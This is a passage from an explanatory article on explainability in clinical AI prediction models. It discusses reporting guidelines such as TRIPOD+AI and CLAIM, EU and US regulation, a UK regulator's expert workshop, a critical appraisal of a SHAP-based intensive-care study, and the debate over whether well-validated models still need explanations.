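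Item 25 may even count against some explainability claims. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), which Collins and colleagues published with the guideline, tells authors to avoid "spin", meaning conclusions that go beyond their findings. A paper that calls its model trustworthy because of untested SHAP plots would seem to draw such a conclusion.

In the same article, Zhang and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI focuses on complete methods, not interpretability, and propose three checks to fill the gap. Researchers would confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resamples to see whether the ranking is stable, and ask whether the top inputs could plausibly affect the disease. These checks are useful, but an explanation could pass all three without being faithful. For example, a faulty method that always ranked age first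 would be stable and plausible for most diseases.

Other items in TRIPOD+AI are more useful for judging an explained model. Authors should say who will use the model, at what point in a patient's care, and what expertise those users need. They should describe any differences between the patients in the development and test data. The expanded checklist treats discrimination and calibration as the minimum measures of performance, so an AUROC alone is not enough. Authors should also provide enough detail, such as code, for others to run the model, which would let other teams test the explanations too.

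### Reporting something is different from doing it well

A study can follow TRIPOD+AI and still be poor. Authors can meet the items on protocol availability, registration and patient involvement by stating that they didn't write a protocol, register the study or involve any patients. A paper that reports terrible calibration also meets the item on performance. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality.

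The *PROBAST+AI* tool (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. None of the domains covers explanations or the people who use them.

Assessors use PROBAST+AI to judge the risk of bias in a model's evaluation. A low risk means the reported performance is probably about right, even if it is bad. Assessors also rate applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the ones they care about. A careful study of a model for intensive care could have a low risk of bias and still be of little use to a family doctor.

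In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (2026), Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, reporting or appraising clinical decision support systems. They warn that researchers may treat detailed reporting guidelines as instructions for running a study, or misuse them as indicators of its quality. Readers who see that a paper "followed TRIPOD+AI" know where to look for information, but they still have to judge what they find.

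Many papers don't report the basics. Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked the 152 machine-learning papers they reviewed against the older 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and the typical paper reported only about 39% of the items that applied to it. Moons and colleagues describe a series of reviews that likewise found most studies of AI prediction models poorly reported and poorly conducted. These reviews cover papers from before TRIPOD+AI, so they can't show whether the new guideline has helped.

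Evidence about explanations is worse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, describes a review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality.

### Guidelines for images, trials and explanations

Other guidelines cover particular kinds of study:

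| Guideline | Studies it covers | What authors should report that bears on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of AI diagnostic tests | How the test's results compare with an accepted reference diagnosis |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Any method used to explain the model, and how they validated it |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in patient care | Who the users were, how often they agreed with the system, and when it changed their minds |
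| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials | How people used the AI, what expertise they needed, and how its output contributed to decisions |
| CLIX-M | Clinicians' evaluations of explanations | Fourteen features of the explanation, including its clinical relevance and its effect on decisions |

CLAIM comes closest to requiring the faithfulness checks that most imaging papers leave out. It doesn't require authors to explain their model, but those who do should report how they checked the explanation. They could still report only that a radiologist found the heatmaps sensible, which checks whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects how the model works.

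DECIDE-AI is probably the most useful of these guidelines for studying reliance. According to Evans and colleagues, researchers following it should report the users' characteristics, an evaluation of usability by established standards, and details such as how users' performance changes as they learn the system. If researchers also report whether the system was right each time a clinician agreed with it or changed their mind, readers can judge whether the reliance was appropriate.

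Of the formal reporting guidelines that Evans and colleagues reviewed, only four asked for any information about the clinicians who would use a system: DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD+AI and SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols. None of the formal guidelines treated clinicians as experts who could help build or check a model. Yet clinicians may be the first to notice that a drug code has changed, or that a blood test reflects the doctor's suspicion more than the patient's illness.

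These guidelines cover reporting, not study design, so they can't require researchers to include a group that sees the prediction without its explanation. A trial that compares an explained model with ordinary care could follow CONSORT-AI fully and still not show whether the explanation helped.

### Three tiers of evidence

A 2026 tutorial on explanations in clinical risk prediction goes further and proposes an order in which researchers should collect evidence. It covers 97 studies from 2019 to 2024, only a minority of which involved clinicians in validating the explanations. The proposal has three tiers:

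1. Researchers compare the explanations with existing medical knowledge and have experts review them. This is the minimum for any paper.
2. They measure how the explanations affect decisions, including accuracy, time taken and confidence.
3. They put the explanations into clinical practice and measure whether people use them and what happens to patients.

The order is practical because an expert review costs much less than a trial and can filter out explanations that nobody understands. Most papers would improve if they met even the first tier properly, with experts writing down what they expected before seeing the explanations.

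But the first tier tests plausibility, and none of the three specifically tests faithfulness. It would be sensible to test faithfulness first, since researchers can do that on a computer before they recruit anyone.

In the second tier, researchers still need to compare the prediction plus its explanation with the prediction alone, because a rise in confidence is not enough, as the insulin study showed.

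### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

- **Article 13, on transparency,** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers also have to supply instructions that cover the system's performance and limitations.
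- **Article 14, on human oversight,** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output and override it, and the article specifically mentions the danger of automation bias.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

Articles 13 and 14 do not specify how a provider should make the output interpretable. A SHAP plot might help, but so might a clear statement of what a 20% risk means, which patients the provider tested the model on, and when the model tends to fail. An explanation that makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice would work against the purpose of Article 14.

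The right in Article 86 does not apply to medical devices, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out, so a patient could not use it to find out why such a device called their scan suspicious. Software for emergency triage may be an exception, because the Act also lists it among the uses that the right covers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires some transparency about automated decisions, but it doesn't create a general right to a technical explanation of every medical decision that involves AI.

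The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Any claim in a 2026 paper that SHAP plots make a device compliant with the Act refers to requirements that don't yet apply and don't mention SHAP.

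### What US regulators require

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

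A company might argue that a SHAP plot meets this condition. The statute doesn't specify a method of explanation, so the argument would depend on what the plot lets a doctor check. The plot shows which measurements influenced the prediction, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the model weighed them correctly. If the plot doesn't accurately reflect how the model made the prediction, the doctor isn't reviewing the real basis for the recommendation.

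The exemption excludes any software that acquires, processes or analyses medical images, so a model that analyses X-rays remains under FDA oversight regardless of how good its explanations are.

For products it does regulate, the FDA has published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators. The June 2024 version encourages manufacturers to describe a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, how they will monitor it after release, and, "where appropriate", how the model works. The principles are not binding, and most of this information concerns the model as a whole rather than its prediction for a particular patient.

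### The UK regulator's expert group

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought together regulators, clinicians and data scientists to discuss what explanations a medical device should give. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's four workshops and a small experiment. Its recommendations are advisory.

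The group examined three heart attack prediction models that the data scientists had trained on artificial records of 10,000 people. The neural network, the hardest of the three to interpret, had the lowest AUROC, at 0.80. Logistic regression scored 0.90 and a random forest 0.96. The regulators said simpler models might be more suitable when they perform about as well as complex ones.

The regulators and clinicians wanted different explanations. The regulators mainly wanted to know which inputs mattered across all patients, because this helped them judge whether a model relied on sensible information. They had little interest in why it made a particular prediction for one patient, as long as clinicians could use that explanation safely. The clinicians valued explanations for individual patients, and they also wanted to know what medical knowledge and data had gone into the model. But they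 found LIME's charts confusing and too slow to read in a busy clinic, although the data scientists had thought them simple.

One of those charts shows the danger of a plausible explanation. The neural network was 97% confident that a patient was at high risk, and LIME listed factors including the patient's age, kidney disease and history of stroke. The group considered these reasons clinically valid, but the prediction was wrong. Another kind of chart showed what would have to change for a patient to become low-risk, and the changes included making the patient younger.

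In the experiment, eight other clinicians each assessed ten artificial patients, first alone and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and its explanations. The network was wrong about two of the ten. The majority of clinicians at first disagreed with it about six patients, but switched to its answer for five of them after seeing its output. This improved their accuracy overall, but for one high-risk patient they replaced a correct diagnosis with the network's wrong one. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

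Alattal and colleagues report an overall increase in accuracy "when using local explanations", meaning explanations of individual predictions. The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the increase, because clinicians saw them at the same time as the prediction and its confidence. It also included only two wrong predictions, too few to show how often clinicians would follow bad advice. It does show that this can happen, even in a tiny study, and the researchers recommend training clinicians to recognise when to disregard a system's advice.

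### Appraising a 2026 paper

Nguyen and Mittal's study of intensive-care patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is a good paper to practise on because it is a fairly typical SHAP paper and discusses its limitations more openly than most.

The paper presents two models that use 54 measurements and other facts from a patient's first day in intensive care. One predicts whether the patient will die there, and the other predicts how long they will stay. Nguyen and Mittal claim that the first model separates patients by risk moderately well, that it still does so in a second dataset, and that SHAP identifies clinically plausible reasons for its predictions. They conclude that SHAP helps turn the numbers into "interpretable clinical insights".

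Nguyen and Mittal developed their model for predicting death on 20,058 patients in MIMIC-IV, of whom 8.9% died in intensive care, and tested it on 11,475 patients in MIMIC-III, where its AUROC was 0.743. Both datasets come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

Nguyen and Mittal compared eight algorithms and write that they chose XGBoost using results from both datasets, so the test was also not entirely separate from the model's development. Choosing an algorithm partly by its test score tends to make that score overstate its performance. The effect here is probably small, because the next best algorithm scored 0.739, but a stricter test would have used MIMIC-III only after they had chosen the algorithm. They also give no confidence interval for the AUROC, although TRIPOD+AI recommends one.

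The AUROC also doesn't show what would happen on the ward. At the chosen cutoff, a predicted risk of about 18%, the model flagged 48% of the patients who died, and 23% of the patients it flagged died. If 90 of every 1,000 patients die, it would flag about 188 patients, including 43 of those who die, and miss the other 47. Nguyen and Mittal chose this cutoff because it gave the best value of a statistic that balances missed deaths against false alarms. They didn't base it on what doctors would do for a flagged patient, and they didn't calculate the net benefit of that action.

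The calibration curve shows that the model underestimated the risk of death for patients it rated as low-risk. This is a problem in a warning system because staff might watch these patients less closely. Nguyen and Mittal say the model would need recalibrating before anyone used its percentages.

The researchers identified patients with atrial fibrillation from diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. Some of those patients may have developed it after their first day in intensive care. A doctor who wanted to use the model on day two wouldn't always know which patients it was meant for.

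In validation, the length-of-stay model explained only 3.8% of the variation in how long patients stayed, and its predictions were wrong by an average of 88.9 hours, nearly four days. Nguyen and Mittal acknowledge that first-day data aren't enough to predict length of stay accurately.

The paper still presents SHAP plots for the model. The most influential inputs included high temperature, early use of a drug to raise blood pressure, and older age. This pattern is "coherent and clinically intuitive", as the paper says, but the model it explains can barely predict anything.

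**Validation of the explanations.** For the model that predicts death, SHAP ranked low urine output first, followed by signs of poor oxygen levels and failing kidneys. Nguyen and Mittal found that this ranking fitted earlier research, but they did not test whether the SHAP values were faithful to the model. They made the plots from the MIMIC-IV patients used to train the model and did not repeat the analysis in MIMIC-III. The paper meets half of the first of the three tiers, because the explanations agree with medical knowledge but independent experts did not review them.

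The ranking also includes norepinephrine, the drug that raises blood pressure, probably as a proxy for how ill patients already were.

Nguyen and Mittal write that their models may not work at other hospitals, and that they did not check the models' accuracy in different ethnic groups, although 73% of the patients were white. They acknowledge that people without training can misinterpret SHAP, that some clinicians may still regard the models as black boxes, and that they did not test the effect on decisions or patients. They put both models on a public website but say that nobody should use it to guide treatment. They state these limitations clearly and correctly, but mostly near the end of the paper, long after the abstract calls the methods "interpretable".

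At this Boston hospital, a model using first-day information can rank patients with atrial fibrillation moderately well by their risk of dying in intensive care. The predicted percentages are not reliable enough to use, and the predictions of length of stay are close to useless. The SHAP plots suggest which inputs the mortality model relies on, and these fit what intensive-care doctors already know about very ill patients. The paper gives no reason to think that showing the plots to a doctor would improve a decision. A team continuing this work would do best to test the predictions on patients from another hospital first, and return to the plots only if the predictions prove accurate there.

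## Does a well-validated model still need an explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether doctors and patients need to know how a model makes its predictions once those predictions have proved accurate at other hospitals. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Some researchers think validation is enough, and some want hospitals to use models that people can understand directly. Others think explanations are useful, or owed to patients, even if they don't improve anyone's accuracy.

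### Why validation might be enough

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published an article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in healthcare. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but not that explanations help a doctor judge a prediction for an individual patient. Cinà and colleagues mostly agree about images, but think the criticism applies less to patient records, where an input such as glucose has a clear meaning.

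*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, argues that trust should come from validation and impact studies, and that explanations can do harm. Doctors may mistake a predictor for a cause, trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge.

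A simulation shows how that last mistake could happen. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, invented a population in which they knew what caused kidney disease. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and tested it on 100,000 more. The model was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its SHAP plot would worry a kidney specialist:

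- Older age lowered the predicted risk, although age was a cause of kidney disease. All the patients were in hospital, and older people are often there for other reasons.
- Insulin was the strongest predictor, although it didn't cause the disease. It stood in for diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs.
- Smoking mattered least, although it caused the disease by raising blood pressure. The model already had blood pressure as an input.

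A doctor would lose a good model by rejecting this one for getting age backwards, but taking its insulin result as advice could seriously harm a patient.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked. According to Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI models the same way. London thinks doctors can use a model without understanding its workings if a randomised trial shows that it helps patients.

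This argument is good when the system has been through such a trial, like the one in the Swedish mammography study, but most models haven't. A drug trial measures what happens to people who are given the drug. Hospitals, however, generally adopt prediction models because of their accuracy in validation studies, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). Those studies don't show what happens when doctors act on the predictions.

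Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats everyone with a certain advanced cancer with radiotherapy. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the people who benefit most. With some invented numbers, the result might look like this:

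| | Everyone treated | Only patients with slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUROC goes up because the model's pessimistic predictions helped cause the deaths it predicted. Calibration would get worse, but that can also happen when a model does good, for example when doctors prevent the heart attacks it predicts. So the hospital would have to compare survival with and without the model to detect the harm. A SHAP plot wouldn't help much, because it would correctly show that fast tumor growth lowers predicted survival, which is what an oncologist would expect.

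Grote adds that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary care, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it couldn't grade. Such failures are a good reason to test models locally and keep testing them, but they don't show that explanations would be a substitute for testing.

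Cinà and colleagues object that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. Blackman and Veerapen think clinical guidelines are a better comparison, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a guideline can state the experts' reasons, which a doctor can then dispute.

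### Could doctors use models they can read?

Rudin argues that hospitals can avoid much of this dispute by using inherently interpretable models. A post hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable copy of it, so nobody would need the black box. An imperfect explanation will sometimes be wrong, and a doctor may not know when. This argument applies less directly to SHAP, which doesn't try to copy the whole model. Rudin would still call SHAP's output a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

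A readable model also lets clinicians see what it leaves out. If a short fall-risk score doesn't include a patient's new sleeping pills, a nurse can see that and watch the patient more closely. With a black box, the nurse would find it harder to tell whether the prediction already reflects the pills, or how much to adjust it.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, and says there is often no significant difference when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Much of the medical evidence supports this. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) cites a 2019 systematic review that found no performance benefit from machine learning over logistic regression. In *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction*, a study of intensive-care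 patients with lung cancer, logistic regression had the highest average AUROC of eight algorithms over 50 random splits of the data. The researchers still added SHAP plots, although for logistic regression these mostly restate the model's coefficients.

Reviews of particular conditions are more mixed. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), while machine-learning models averaged 0.81 with a wider range (0.65 to 0.98). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery. Machine learning scored higher in external validation, 0.846 compared with 0.775, but the difference was not statistically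 significant, and only two of the six studies used machine learning.

Simple models can do much worse on other kinds of data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven non-medical benchmarks. On one, XGBoost scored 0.638 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a decision tree scored 0.448 and logistic regression scored 0.224. A neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.634, so the large loss came from the very simple models and not from interpretability itself. Something similar may be true of medical images. Grote doubts that simple models are feasible there but favours networks with interpretable parts, and MedicalPatchNet lost almost no accuracy on chest X-rays.

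Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument against Rudin. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can't be better than the best model overall. This is true, but the two could perform equally well, and researchers rarely find the best possible model. With a few hundred patients, a flexible algorithm may learn accidental patterns that a simpler one would miss. Researchers can find out which kind performs better only by fitting both and testing them on new patients.

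Logistic regression isn't always readable. The ECG study's logistic regression model used hundreds of measurements, and Epic kept its original sepsis model secret. A readable version of Epic's model would have needed external validation just as much. Carriero and colleagues point out that a fully transparent model can also mislead people about causes, because its coefficients describe associations.

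### Finding faults before patients meet them

The best-known argument for looking inside a model comes from research on pneumonia, which Virgolin and Cinà describe in *Black box AI Models*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die. One, made of readable rules, gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients had died less often because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got more attention, not because asthma protects people from pneumonia.

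The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but it would have been dangerous if a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home. External validation might not have exposed the problem, because other hospitals may also have sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A trial could have exposed it, but perhaps only after patients had died. A later team found the same pattern and changed its model so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

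This is strong evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough, but it supports readable models more directly than SHAP plots or heatmaps, because in both cases researchers found the pattern by reading a model rather than by applying a post hoc method to a black box.

Post hoc explanations can still help developers who treat them as clues. Cinà and colleagues suggest using them to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. The kidney simulation shows why developers shouldn't discard a model just because its explanation looks odd. They need to find out why older age lowers the predicted risk, then decide whether that pattern will hold where doctors will use the model. They can also retrain the model without a suspicious input or test it on other patients, so a misleading explanation may only delay them.

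Auditors have a harder job, because the company that built a model may want to hide its faults. Cinà and colleagues warn that people can deliberately fool SHAP. Because SHAP can use predictions for impossible patients, a dishonest company could make its model behave well only on those patients. An auditor who suspects discrimination should compare the model's errors across groups of real patients, which doesn't require an explanation. Access to the model would then be more useful than the company's plots for finding out why one group fares worse.

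### What clinicians need

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues that clinicians are responsible for the decision, so they need explanations they can check against their own knowledge. But the framework gives a model a better interpretability score partly for relying on the inputs experts expect, so the score reflects plausibility as well as faithfulness.

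Blackman and Veerapen reply that clinicians can act responsibly without such an explanation. They can consider the model's track record, whether the patient resembles those in its training data, and everything else they know about the case. Grote worries that clinicians who have only a prediction and the model's record of accuracy will defer to the model. That is a real danger, but clinicians often defer to models that come with explanations too.

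*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't exactly reproduce how the model works. Doctors often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them, yet colleagues rely on those explanations. However, colleagues also have other reasons to trust a doctor, such as training and past results, and the nearest equivalent for a model is validation.

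Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with a prediction and a heatmap than with the prediction alone. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, so heatmaps can help. But the gain is larger than in the other imaging experiments that separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, and Haag's meta-analysis found an average benefit close to zero. A hospital shouldn't expect a similar gain without testing its own explanations.

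### What patients are owed

Some ethicists argue that patients can't give informed consent if nobody can explain the prediction behind their treatment. Blackman and Veerapen disagree, because patients already consent to treatment for conditions with no known cause. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that doctors can't explain biomedically. Patients need to know the likely benefits and risks of a treatment, and perhaps that a model influenced the recommendation and how often the model is wrong. Grote thinks a clinician or a consent form should convey information about the model, because interpreting charts is too much of a burden for patients.

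Patients may also ask why they are at risk and what they can do about it. Carriero and colleagues point out that these are questions about causes, which SHAP can't answer. The kidney model's plot could make insulin look dangerous to someone with diabetes. For patients, a post hoc explanation may be worse than none unless a clinician interprets it.

The case for explanations is stronger when a model helps decide who gets a scarce resource, such as an organ. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda et al., 2022) argues that procedural fairness requires explainability in such decisions. A person who is refused a transplant needs to know why in order to challenge the decision.

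An explanation helps a patient appeal a score only if it gives the model's real reason. For example, an explanation might attribute a patient's low score to a kidney test that the patient can prove was wrong. If the model relied on something else, correcting the test might not change the score, and the appeal would fail. A readable scoring rule is much better for this purpose because patients and their doctors can recalculate the score.

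Blackman and Veerapen accept that fairness rules out letting a black box make such decisions alone. They think a committee could still use one for advice, because the committee could give its own reasons and hear an appeal. This works only if the committee makes the decision itself. If it almost always follows the score, its stated reasons, like an inaccurate heatmap, may not show what produced the decision.

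### Which disagreements could data settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could test:

| Question | A study that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Would a readable model be less accurate for this task? | Develop both kinds on the same patients and compare them at new hospitals |
| Can training stop clinicians from treating SHAP values as causes? | Train a random half of the clinicians, then ask everyone which inputs they would treat |
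| Can experts recognise bad models from their explanations? | Have experts rate the explanations before external validation, then see whether the models they rejected do worse |

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* argues that clinicians are used to nuanced thinking and can decide for themselves once they know the danger. That may be right, but a short warning under a chart probably isn't enough training, since medical students did no better than guessing when asked what SHAP percentages meant.

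Other disagreements are about values. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 patients have sepsis, and a black box detects 410 of them while a readable model detects 400, with the same number of false alarms. Researchers can establish that ten-patient difference in a study, but they can't determine from it how many additional missed cases, if any, are acceptable in exchange for a model that doctors can check and patients can challenge.

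Whether a well-validated model still needs an explanation could reasonably depend on the decision. For a sepsis alarm, most patients would probably prefer the more accurate model, since a nurse can examine them without knowing why the alarm went off. For allocating donated livers, people might accept a slightly less accurate rule if they could see how it worked and object to it. They might want that ability even if no appeal ever succeeded and nobody's health improved, so a trial that measured only health would not measure what they cared about.
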